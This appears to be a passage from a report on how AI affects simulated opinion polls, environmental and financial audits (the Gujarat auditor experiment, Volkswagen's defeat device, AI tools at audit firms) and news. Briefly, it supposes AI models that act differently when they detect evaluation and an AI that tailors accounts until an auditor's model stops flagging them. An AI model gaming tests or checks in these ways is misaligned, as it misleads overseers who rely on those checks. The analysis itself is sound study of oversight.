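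The finding may well be true, but readers had no reason to suspect that nobody had been interviewed, and they couldn't have told from the sentence if Aaru's model had been wrong.

Companies that sell simulations have a reasonable case, since simulations are fast and cheap and let a company test an idea it does not want to leak. Key suggests that ministers could do the same with budget proposals, which now often reach the press before the government has decided on them. Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant is building such tools for a mayoral campaign in Britain, says the tools could suggest topics to canvassers street by street and his company could update the underlying model daily. Established pollsters are interested too. In 2024 YouGov bought a company that makes simulated respondents, and Morris and colleagues report that Gallup has begun researching whether the technology could work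 for its business.

Not everyone in the industry would use simulations in politics. James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells AI personas, hopes policymakers will consult them, but he told Key that politicians should also speak to real people. Nash said there was little appetite for simulated answers in government policy because they still lack credibility.

The strongest case for simulated answers combines them with real ones. Suppose a pollster interviews 500 people, and 50% approve of a policy. A simulation of the same 500 people puts approval at 58%, which is 8 points too high. The pollster then simulates 10,000 more people, gets 57%, and subtracts the 8 points to reach an estimate of 49%. If the model predicts individual answers well, this estimate can be more precise than one from the 500 interviews alone, and the interviews still correct the model when it is wrong. Manoel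 Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Key that researchers have a fairly well-established framework for combining the two. Simply adding simulated people to a sample provides no such correction. One American firm did this in 2026, when it added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 real respondents.

### How accurate simulations are

Verasight, an American survey company, has compared simulated answers with those of its own panel. It sells interviews with real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it has published its methods and prompts. In the first test, Morris and colleagues described 1,500 real respondents to a language model and asked it to predict each person's answers. Its estimate of overall approval of Trump was off by about 4 points, but it predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved, and errors for some small groups reached 30 points.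 A later test used 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care and technology, and the average error was 14.5 points for each possible answer.

For their fourth test, the researchers tried to build the best simulation they could. They drew 1,000 profiles from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each profile's party, ideology and past vote. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 how likely a person with each profile was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The error averaged 6.6 points but varied greatly between questions.

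| Question | Average error per answer (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party to vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Whether the US military operation in Iran was a good use of taxpayers' money | 4.6 |
| Whether Washington, DC should become a state | 8.8 |
| Whether to deport all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| How Congress should balance taxes and spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

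The first two errors are close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Party loyalty largely determines the answers to both questions, and a model can learn from thousands of published poll results on Trump's approval. Another estimate is also least useful for these two questions.

Simulating ten times as many people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Polling more real people reduces chance error, but simulating more people repeats the model's mistakes more consistently. Combining models from OpenAI and Anthropic also left the error almost unchanged, which suggests that the models share many mistakes and that their simulations may agree even when both are wrong.

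The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the characteristics of real members of its own survey panel and had the model answer the same surveys they had. Each of the three surveys had between 3,398 and 6,700 simulated respondents (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The results were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026).

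Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found much less disagreement among simulated respondents than among real people. In one case, 98% of simulated respondents said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of real Americans. When asked how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 40% of real adults but only 3% of simulated ones answered "not at all well." Strong praise was also rarer in the simulation. Anyone relying on it would have thought the public's views were mild and missed how angry many people were.

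A simulation can lose a minority if the model gives every profile its most likely answer. Suppose that, judging by their profiles, 1,000 people each have a 30% chance of having a certain complaint. About 300 of them will have it, but the simulation will show no complaints at all, because "no" is the best guess for each person. Verasight's fourth test avoided this by asking the model for probabilities, though that didn't solve its other problems.

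No single correction would fix these results, because simulations err in different directions. In Verasight's fourth test, simulated Democrats and Republicans were too similar, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Pew's simulation, by contrast, tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

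Simulation companies reply that these experiments are simpler than their commercial systems. Ben Warner, a co-founder of one such company, Electric Twin, argues that a researcher's failure to make the method work does not show that a company with more money and time would fail too. His point is fair, but the companies publish few results that outsiders can check. The day before the 2024 election, Aaru's forecast had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. This is only weak evidence against the method, since conventional forecasts also put the race close to even.

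### Can a simulation find a new grievance?

A simulated answer depends on the invented person's profile, the model's training data and whatever the pollster adds to the prompt. If none of these contains any trace of a grievance, the simulation will give the same result whether or not the grievance exists.

Suppose health insurers adopt an AI system in the spring that wrongly rejects many claims, and by summer the share of people satisfied with their insurer has fallen from 70% to 55%. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people would show roughly 55%, give or take three points. A poll simulated with a model trained the previous winter would still show about 70%. Simulating 100,000 people would make that figure look more certain without correcting it.

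The argument is weaker when people react to something new in a familiar way. Verasight's questions about Iran and Venezuela both concerned recent military action, but the simulation's error was 4.6 points on Iran and 12.8 on Venezuela. The Iran question asked for a judgement that tends to follow party loyalty. The Venezuela question asked how much people had heard about the strike, which party loyalty predicts poorly. The simulation was also off by 8.8 points on DC statehood, an old issue, so novelty was not the only source of error.

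Neither military question fully tests the claim, because each described what had happened before asking the model about it. A pollster who can describe a grievance in a question already knows about it. The harder test is whether a simulation would raise a complaint that nobody had mentioned, and Verasight's fixed lists of answers could not show that. Polls of real people often have the same limitation, because they use fixed lists too. Open-ended questions do better, since someone asked to name the country's biggest problem can mention her insurer. New complaints are most likely to appear in open-ended answers, but a third of respondents in one sample used AI for these, and a model may replace new complaints with familiar ones.

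The 2026 midterm elections tested simulated polls on results that no model could have learned in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated forecasts for 14 Senate races, fixed five weeks before the vote, with averages of real polls from the same day. On a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, the simulation missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polls missed it by 6.4. On average, the simulation was 5.7 points too favorable to Republicans, and the polls were 3.8 points too favorable to them.

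Verasight had matched its simulated voters to the 2024 election results and to newer national figures on party loyalty. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, groups whose party history is a poor guide to their votes. This pattern would fit a simulation that relied too heavily on old loyalties and missed new discontent. The comparison can't prove this explanation, partly because some voters may have changed their minds in the last five weeks. But such changes would have affected the polls too, and the polls were still more accurate.

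The polls and the simulation erred in the same direction, so anyone who used the simulation to check the polls would have become more confident in a mistake. They probably erred the same way because both relied on the past. In his newsletter, Strength In Numbers (2026), Morris attributes most of the polling error to the models that pollsters use to guess who will vote. The models that relied most on whether people had voted before appear to have been the worst.

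Some companies give their simulations current news. When Verasight tried this, the answers to most questions got worse, because the simulated people all moved towards the opinion that the news briefing implied. Better methods may solve that problem. But a simulation that relies on the news for information about grievances can only show those that reporters have already found, so it is not an independent check on the news. For example, a simulation based on Chinese newspapers in 1959 would have described villagers as well fed during a famine.

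If simulated results increasingly replace polls of real people in the public record, later models will also have less real opinion data to learn from and will be trained partly on earlier models' guesses. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that replacing human answers could, in the extreme, cut opinion research off from the people it claims to represent.

### What pollsters should disclose

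In spring 2026 a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, recommended rules for using AI. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) would require every survey that uses AI to disclose the tasks AI performed, the number of human respondents, and how people validated and supervised the AI's work. It also suggests fuller disclosure for studies that others will need to reproduce or audit.

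The number of human respondents is the most useful of these for a reader. Axios did not print this number, which was zero, beside the figure about doctors and nurses.

The task force regards simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. It finds them useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it, for example to find answers that lead to the wrong next question. It has serious doubts about using them in place of people, and avoids the term "synthetic sample" because no sample has been drawn. It also warns against assuming that a model that does well on one task will do well on another, or will still do well after an update. Finally, it warns against relying only on language models to check the work of language models.

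Rothschild and colleagues point out that simulation is most tempting for groups that are expensive to reach, which are probably the groups it simulates least accurately. Models tend to have less data about people who rarely answer surveys, so a new grievance among recent immigrants or remote farmers would be especially easy to miss.

Disclosure helps much less with synthetic respondents, because a pollster who doesn't detect the AI agents in a panel will honestly count them as human. The recommendations are also aimed at people who design and run surveys, not at the vendors who supply the answers. Pollsters could require suppliers to verify their members' identities, or pay for randomly chosen samples. Either would raise costs for an industry that turned to online panels partly to save money.

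### What elections can check

Elections are the best outside check on polls. Officials count the votes without using any pollster's panel or model, and rival parties watch the count. Everyone learns the result at the same time and can see whether the polls were wrong.

In November 2026 the polls got the direction right but understated how well Democrats would do. Across 27 races for governor and Senate, they understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). Senate errors ranged from under 1 point in Kansas to almost 9 in Texas and Georgia. Polls put Democrats ahead by nearly 9 points in the national House vote, which Democrats won by a little under 14. Strength In Numbers, using a somewhat different set of races, found an average error of 3.5 points towards the Republicans, compared with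 a typical error of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998.

*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares the accuracy of five pollsters in the closest Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson missed by 7.15. Each pollster had polled only four to six of these races, so luck may explain part of the difference.

An election result shows that a poll was wrong more clearly than it shows why. Because the better samples looked politically representative, Morris thinks pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. Pew thinks it is too early to tell, since records of who voted take time to compile. A sample that looks representative could still include synthetic respondents, because Westwood's agents reported ordinary party loyalties.

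Comparing polls with election results can also fail to reveal a small amount of interference. Thirty false answers in a poll of 1,500 move the margin by about two points, which is less than the typical error. Someone could therefore tamper with polls throughout a campaign without making the errors look unusual afterwards. The bias might become visible if it were repeated over several elections, but pollsters change their methods between elections, which makes the pattern hard to interpret.

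The more serious gap is that an election tests only whether a poll correctly measured support for the candidates. It does not show whether the poll was right about why people were unhappy, how strongly they felt or what they wanted the government to do, and it cannot test a poll of teenagers or others who cannot vote. Between elections, a government may rely on polls for years without any comparable check. Polls on many issues are also rare, as Westwood notes, so a single false one can shape what the media report.

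A pollster's accuracy in elections is limited evidence that its other polls are accurate. Verasight's simulation had an average error of 1.8 points on voting for Congress and 11 points on taxes and spending, using the same model and invented people. If clients chose pollsters only by their election record, that record would become a proxy for general accuracy. Pollsters could then improve their record by refining their guesses about turnout while their other answers got worse.

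Records outside polling can fill some of this gap. A pollster can ask people whether they received unemployment benefits last year and compare the total with the government's count. If far too many say yes, the sample is flawed, though a careful AI agent might give plausible answers to such questions. There is usually no record of how people feel about their treatment by an insurer, a school or an automated system. The main check on a poll about those feelings is another poll that reaches people in a different way, such as by knocking on their doors.

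## Audits: Gujarat's factories, Volkswagen's diesels and AI in accounting

Factories, cars and company accounts are easier to check than opinions, because someone can put a probe in the chimney, drive the car or ask the bank for the balance. In an audit, an outsider makes such checks so that others can rely on what a company reports about itself. The audit is informative only if a company with something to hide would tend to get a worse result. Audits in the Indian state of Gujarat did not meet this condition because the factories chose and paid their auditors. The emissions test that Volkswagen's diesels passed did not meet it either, because the company knew in advance how the cars would be tested. Both weaknesses matter for the AI tools that accounting firms have begun to use.

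### Auditors whom the factories paid

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors can lose their licences for filing false reports, and they may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

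Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although sampling and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review, but the audits continued.

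The researchers then worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. In 2009 they randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
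3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The remaining factories, the control group, kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with true pollution under both systems. The table gives the results for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution.

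| Particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Control group: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Control group: just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| New system: just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 39% | 14% |

A clean audit report was weak evidence that a factory was within the limit. Of every 100 control factories, about 59 were over the limit, but auditors reported only seven as over. Even if all seven reports were correct, 52 of the 93 factories with clean reports were over the limit. A factory that passed its audit therefore had at least a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with about 59% for all control factories.

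Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. Almost three-quarters of the reports fell in a narrow band just below the limit. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so some factories may have run their filters harder on the day, which could explain part of the gap but hardly explains this clustering. Auditors invented figures just under the limit for very clean factories too, probably because it cost less than measuring the real ones.

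Across all pollutants, control auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund paid it. This suggests that the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest people.

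Factories in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty control factories. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

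Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Better detection therefore reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on the result.

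Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Still, each part would probably be weak alone. Auditors could pocket a higher fee without measuring accurately if nobody checked their readings. Repeat measurements would do less if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work still has a reason to invent the results.

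The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They caution that the effects might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors when Congress was reforming the industry in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. Random assignment would need some changes to work for company accounts. Accountants take time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

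### A test the cars could recognise

An honest auditor with an accurate instrument can still get a misleading result. To certify a car for sale in the United States, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds and measures the exhaust. Manufacturers know the sequence, and a car's software can recognise it.

Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in about 2006. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen engineer pleads guilty* reports that one of them admitted he and his colleagues realised they could not meet the stricter American emissions limits. They wrote software to recognise whether the car was taking the standard test or being driven normally. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes the result as a second calibration, a set of engine settings meant to run only during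 certification. In normal driving, the software made the controls on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to asthma and other lung disease, less effective.

The discovery came from a project meant to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were feasible. Researchers had measured high emissions from diesels on European roads, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, planned to test diesels sold in the United States, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work. The award was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

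In the spring of 2013 the team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes in California, through city traffic, along highways and up a mountain. It also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, though the summary of the team's report did not identify the makes. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) found in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road and the other 5 to 20 times.

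Both cars passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The usual explanations for a gap between road and laboratory results did not fit. The team had checked the cars for faults and found none. The engines were already warm on the road, whereas the laboratory test starts with a cold engine, which normally pollutes more.

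A high reading on the road does not prove cheating. The third car, a BMW X5, met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain route. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on the long drive but stayed within it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating and confined their conclusions to the three cars. They found that the laboratory result was a poor guide to emissions in ordinary driving, but regulators had to do further work to find the reason.

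The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the limit for the smaller engines and up to nine times for the larger ones. About 590,000 American vehicles had the software. The first went on sale in 2008, so the gap between test and road emissions had existed for about five years before the university measured it and seven before the public learned of it.

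| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2006 | Engineers begin to design the engine and its test-detecting software |
| 2008 | Sales begin in the United States |
| Spring 2013 | The university team tests the cars on the road |
| May 2014 | The team delivers its final report |
| December 2014 | Regulators receive notice of a voluntary recall |
| 3 September 2015 | Volkswagen engineers admit the deception to California's regulator |
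| 18 September 2015 | The EPA issues a public notice of violation |

Sixteen months passed between the final report and the public notice, although the team had presented its findings at an open meeting in San Diego in spring 2014. CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports that much of the media missed them, but that the EPA was there. Correction did not have to wait until the public knew, because an agency with the power to act had the information. If the EPA had been weaker, or unwilling to confront a large company, the report might have had little effect.

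The first notice also covered only the smaller engines. In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen over larger engines from model years 2014 to 2016, and company officials then told the agency that all their larger diesels sold in the United States since 2009 had such a device. Investigators needed two more months to learn the full extent of the cheating after the method became public.

Regulators had reason to look for this kind of cheating much earlier, because they knew a decade before the first of these Volkswagens went on sale that an engine could be built to recognise a test. In 1998 the same university group had helped expose similar devices in truck engines made by Caterpillar and Cummins, according to CarAdvice. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such devices and no longer rely only on laboratory testing, as NACS's *EPA Will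 Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported.

Road tests are harder to cheat on because traffic, hills and weather vary. To be sure of passing, a car would have to run cleanly whenever conditions looked like ordinary driving, so it would be clean in everyday use. This works only if the details of the tests are unpredictable. If regulators always used the same route and equipment, a manufacturer could program its cars to recognise those too.

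Volkswagen's auditors were better placed than Gujarat's, since the government laboratory had an accurate instrument and no reason to please the company, but its test was predictable. Volkswagen's cheating required people to decide to cheat and write the software. A machine-learning system trained to minimise emissions on one fixed test might develop settings that are clean during the test and dirty elsewhere without anyone asking for this. AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated raise a similar worry.

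### What accounting firms use AI for

In company audits, the company pays the auditor, which was also the main feature of Gujarat's old system. They differ in that the large accounting firms have valuable reputations to protect and regulators inspect their work. AI changes how these firms gather and examine evidence, but so far they have little systematic evidence of whether it improves their audits.

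Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined in its *Thematic Review* (2025) how the country's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools. These tools include ordinary data analysis software as well as AI. Some firms were using machine learning to search all of a company's journal entries (the individual records in its accounts) or all its sales for unusual or risky ones. They used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots, which helped staff but did not produce audit evidence.

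All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, for instance by comparing its output with the expected answer. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets. Such a target is a proxy, because teams can meet it by running the tool whether or not it finds anything they would have missed.

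The FRC also found that only two firms stated a tool's limitations in the documents used to approve it, though others covered them in training or guidance. Some tools were already in use before the formal approval process existed and had never gone through it. The firms acknowledged that their procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI, such as biased or unexplainable outputs, and were planning changes. The regulator urged them to act as soon as possible, since audit teams were already using the tools.

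The firms supplied this information in 2024, so it predates much of the recent progress in AI. The FRC (2025) issued its first guidance on AI in audits in the same week as the review. The guidance works through a hypothetical tool and explains what firms should document. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* (2025), from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator and says firms are adopting AI tools "at pace". The FRC has since published guidance on generative and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps).

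The review does not describe any audit that failed because of AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because the regulator examined how firms approve tools and did not re-examine the audits. A firm that doesn't measure a tool's effect on audit quality could easily overlook a gradual decline. An audit that misses an error looks the same as one with no error to find, and the difference may emerge only when the company corrects its accounts or collapses.

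### The same model on both sides

Suppose a company uses an AI model to record its invoices. The company pays £100,000 to repair a roof, which should reduce this year's profit by the full amount. The model misclassifies the repair as an improvement, so the company spreads the cost over ten years and deducts only £10,000 this year. Its reported profit is therefore £90,000 too high. The auditor's tool runs on the same vendor's model and makes the same mistake, so the auditor agrees with the company even though neither has done anything dishonest.

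Here the company's records and the audit share a source of error, so the audit is not an independent check. Choosing the auditor at random would not help if every auditor used this model. Nor would paying the auditor from a central fund, since the auditor already wants the right answer. Gujarat's reform worked because the auditors could measure pollution accurately once they had a reason to.

A shared mistake like this could raise or lower reported profit, but the errors could plausibly become one-sided. Managers are more likely to question an entry that unexpectedly reduces profit than one that increases it. If the vendor retrains its model on their corrections, the model will gradually stop making mistakes that understate profit and keep making those that overstate it. An auditor using the retrained model would then tend to accept overstated profits, even though nobody had asked for a lenient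 audit.

Sharing a model would also make the audit more predictable. A company that can run the auditor's model can test its accounts in advance and reword or rearrange entries until the model no longer flags them. An AI system told to prepare accounts that pass the audit might do this by default. Passing would then show mainly that the accounts had been tailored to the test, as Volkswagen's cars were.

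It is hard to tell how common this is. The FRC did not examine whether auditors and their clients use the same models. It did find that most firms preferred to build their own tools or get them from their international networks rather than buy them, which should reduce the overlap. But a tool built in-house can still run on an outside vendor's model. The FRC suggests that firms consider the source and version of the underlying model when approving AI tools. An auditor who recorded these could ask the client for the same details and compare them.

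American law limits the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits, because the extra business could make the auditor reluctant to object. Using the same software vendor as the client creates a different problem, because the auditor could repeat the client's mistakes even if it earns nothing from the arrangement.

Compliance audits may be more exposed to proxy drift if they consist mostly of reading documents. A factory could use a language model to write its safety logs, and an inspector could use the same model to judge whether the logs are complete. The logs might improve every year without anyone looking at a machine. In both Gujarat and California, people found the true pollution levels by measuring them directly.

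### Testing every transaction

The best argument for AI in audits is that it can examine every record. People can read only a small part of a large company's records, so auditors have traditionally relied heavily on samples. Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments and one of them is a large fraud. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Software that examines every payment will check the fraudulent one, and may flag it because the supplier has no other customers or because someone approved the payment at three in the morning.

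The result is different when an error is common. Suppose the company's model has misrecorded 1,000 of the 100,000 payments in the same way, and the auditor's tool makes the same mistake. The tool may examine all 100,000 and accept every one. An accountant who carefully reads a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors, and can then look for others like it. A tool that searches for unusual entries might miss these errors even if it ran on a different model, because 1,000 entries with the same mistake may not look unusual.

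Software that tests every entry is better at finding rare oddities, while a random sample checked by people is better at finding widespread mistakes that look normal. Proxy drift is likely to resemble the widespread mistakes. If AI systems keep many companies' books in a slightly flattering way, each entry will look ordinary and resemble competitors' entries. A firm that dropped its human sample because software now tests everything would lose the check most likely to reveal this.

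Full testing also leaves auditors with a lot to follow up. Suppose ten of the 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a tool flags nine of them along with 1% of the honest payments. The auditors then have about 1,009 flagged payments to check, of which fewer than one in a hundred is fraudulent. A flagged payment is still about 90 times as likely to be fraudulent as one chosen at random, but staff who find nothing wrong in a hundred flags in a row may begin to clear them without much thought.

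A tool that tests every transaction still tests only what the company has recorded. If managers have left a debt out of the books, there is no entry to test. The six firms told the FRC that audit teams are responsible for checking that the data they put into a tool are complete and accurate, though some firms' documents did not explicitly require this. The check needs evidence from outside the company, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance, a supplier's record of what it is owed or a count of the goods in a warehouse. AI can help request and compare such evidence, which is useful because the company did not produce it.

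### Repeat checks on AI audits

Gujarat's repeat measurements suggest how firms could obtain the information that the FRC found missing. A regulator could randomly select some of the entries that an AI tool had accepted and give them to accountants who don't use the tool and aren't paid by the audit firm. The accountants would trace each entry to a bank, a supplier or a physical object. If they found errors in 10 of 1,000 entries, the regulator could estimate that roughly 1% of the entries the tool accepts are wrong, and could see whether that share was rising.

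Regulators could also plant errors, much as officials could hide faults in factories to test the inspectors in Christiano's story. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this, but they didn't need it in Gujarat because pollution varies enough by itself. An accounting regulator could alter some entries in a copy of a company's books and run the auditor's tool on the copy. This is cheap and gives a clear score, but if the planted errors followed a pattern, developers could train their tools to find that pattern and little else. Randomly checking real entries is slower but can find unexpected errors.

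A low price would be a less useful warning than it was in Gujarat, where an audit that cost less than the laboratory work was good evidence that someone had skipped that work. AI lowers the cost of both real checks and convincing paperwork for checks that nobody did, so a low fee no longer distinguishes between them. Regulators would have to look at the work itself. Human rechecks will probably account for a growing share of an audit's cost as the rest gets cheaper, and firms competing on price will be tempted to cut them, which is one reason for a regulator or a central fund to pay.

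Some figures in a company's accounts can't be checked when they are published because they depend on events that haven't happened yet. A bank, for example, has to estimate how many of its loans customers will fail to repay. The best check is to compare the estimate with what borrowers repay over the following years. That comparison is hard to fake, but it may come as late as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did. In the meantime, an auditor can have a second person or a different model make the estimate without seeing the first one, and investigate any large difference.

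## News written, selected and summarised by AI

The public usually learns of unemployment rates and audit findings through journalists, who also report many things that no official has measured. Faulty news coverage can therefore block correction even when the statistics, polls and audits are sound.

Suppose the hospitals in a region start using software that decides when patients can go home. The average stay falls from five days to four, and managers report a success. Nurses at six hospitals notice that some patients come back sicker, but each nurse sees only a few cases and assumes her ward has been unlucky. A reporter who talks to nurses at all six can connect the cases. Once the story is on the front page, the nurses know about one another's patients, and the health minister knows that voters have heard about them too.

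AI can draft an article about the wards, choose who sees it, or summarise it for someone who never opens it.

### Articles drafted by AI

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit of 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Detection software classified roughly 9% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers, at papers with certain owners, and in articles on topics such as weather and technology. The figure depends on the detector's accuracy and is more than a year old.

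An AI-drafted weather report probably does little harm. The concentration of AI-written articles in local papers is more worrying, because a story like the one about the hospitals often starts there, and a small town may have no second paper to correct a mistake. Articles that the detector flagged were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain hallucinated (invented) claims. This ratio doesn't show how common such claims are. If one unflagged article in 1,000 contained one, about one flagged article in 120 would. Papers that rely on AI may also have fewer editors, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

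Readers can seldom tell which articles were written with AI. When the researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, they found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed any use of AI. Someone who reads the same account in two papers may therefore think two reporters confirmed it, even if both papers gave the same press release to the same model.

At three of the largest newspapers, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. Prominent public figures had written many of the flagged pieces.

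### Feeds that choose the news

Recommender systems, which predict what each person will click, watch or share, now determine much of what readers see. In 2026, social media and video networks became the most widely used way of getting news online. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people surveyed used them for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. The figures come from an annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

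A recommender can hide a problem from readers without changing any article, by showing them fewer stories about it. Amartya Sen observed that India's newspapers covered famine much better than chronic undernourishment. A recommender trained on clicks could widen that gap, because stories about slow changes, such as hospital readmissions rising by 1% a month, attract fewer clicks.

Experiments have found that social media feeds have surprisingly little effect on what people believe. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reported that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political knowledge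 and polarisation did not change significantly.

This is good evidence against the idea that a ranked feed quickly changes its readers' politics. It is weaker evidence about a society in which nearly everyone has such a feed, because everyone else's feed stayed ranked during the experiment, so politicians and publishers still had the same reasons to write for the ranking. The researchers also measured what people believed, but not whether they knew what others had seen.

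### Chatbots as news sources

Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, but only 1% of people call AI their main source. Among the youngest adults, 17% use chatbots for news each week. Press Gazette notes that such use is not rising in Britain or the United States. Survey estimates also vary. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* reports that the British regulator Ofcom found one in five people in Britain use AI apps as a source of news.

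Chatbot users seem to check sources more often than some coverage suggests. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original article. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% amounts to roughly 45% of users. But The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* put the 4% next to a figure for active users, as though 96% of them rarely looked at a source, a kind of error that appeared in summaries long before chatbots.

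The best-known test of news answers from chatbots is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC carried out with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from audiences, in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any slant added by the assistant.

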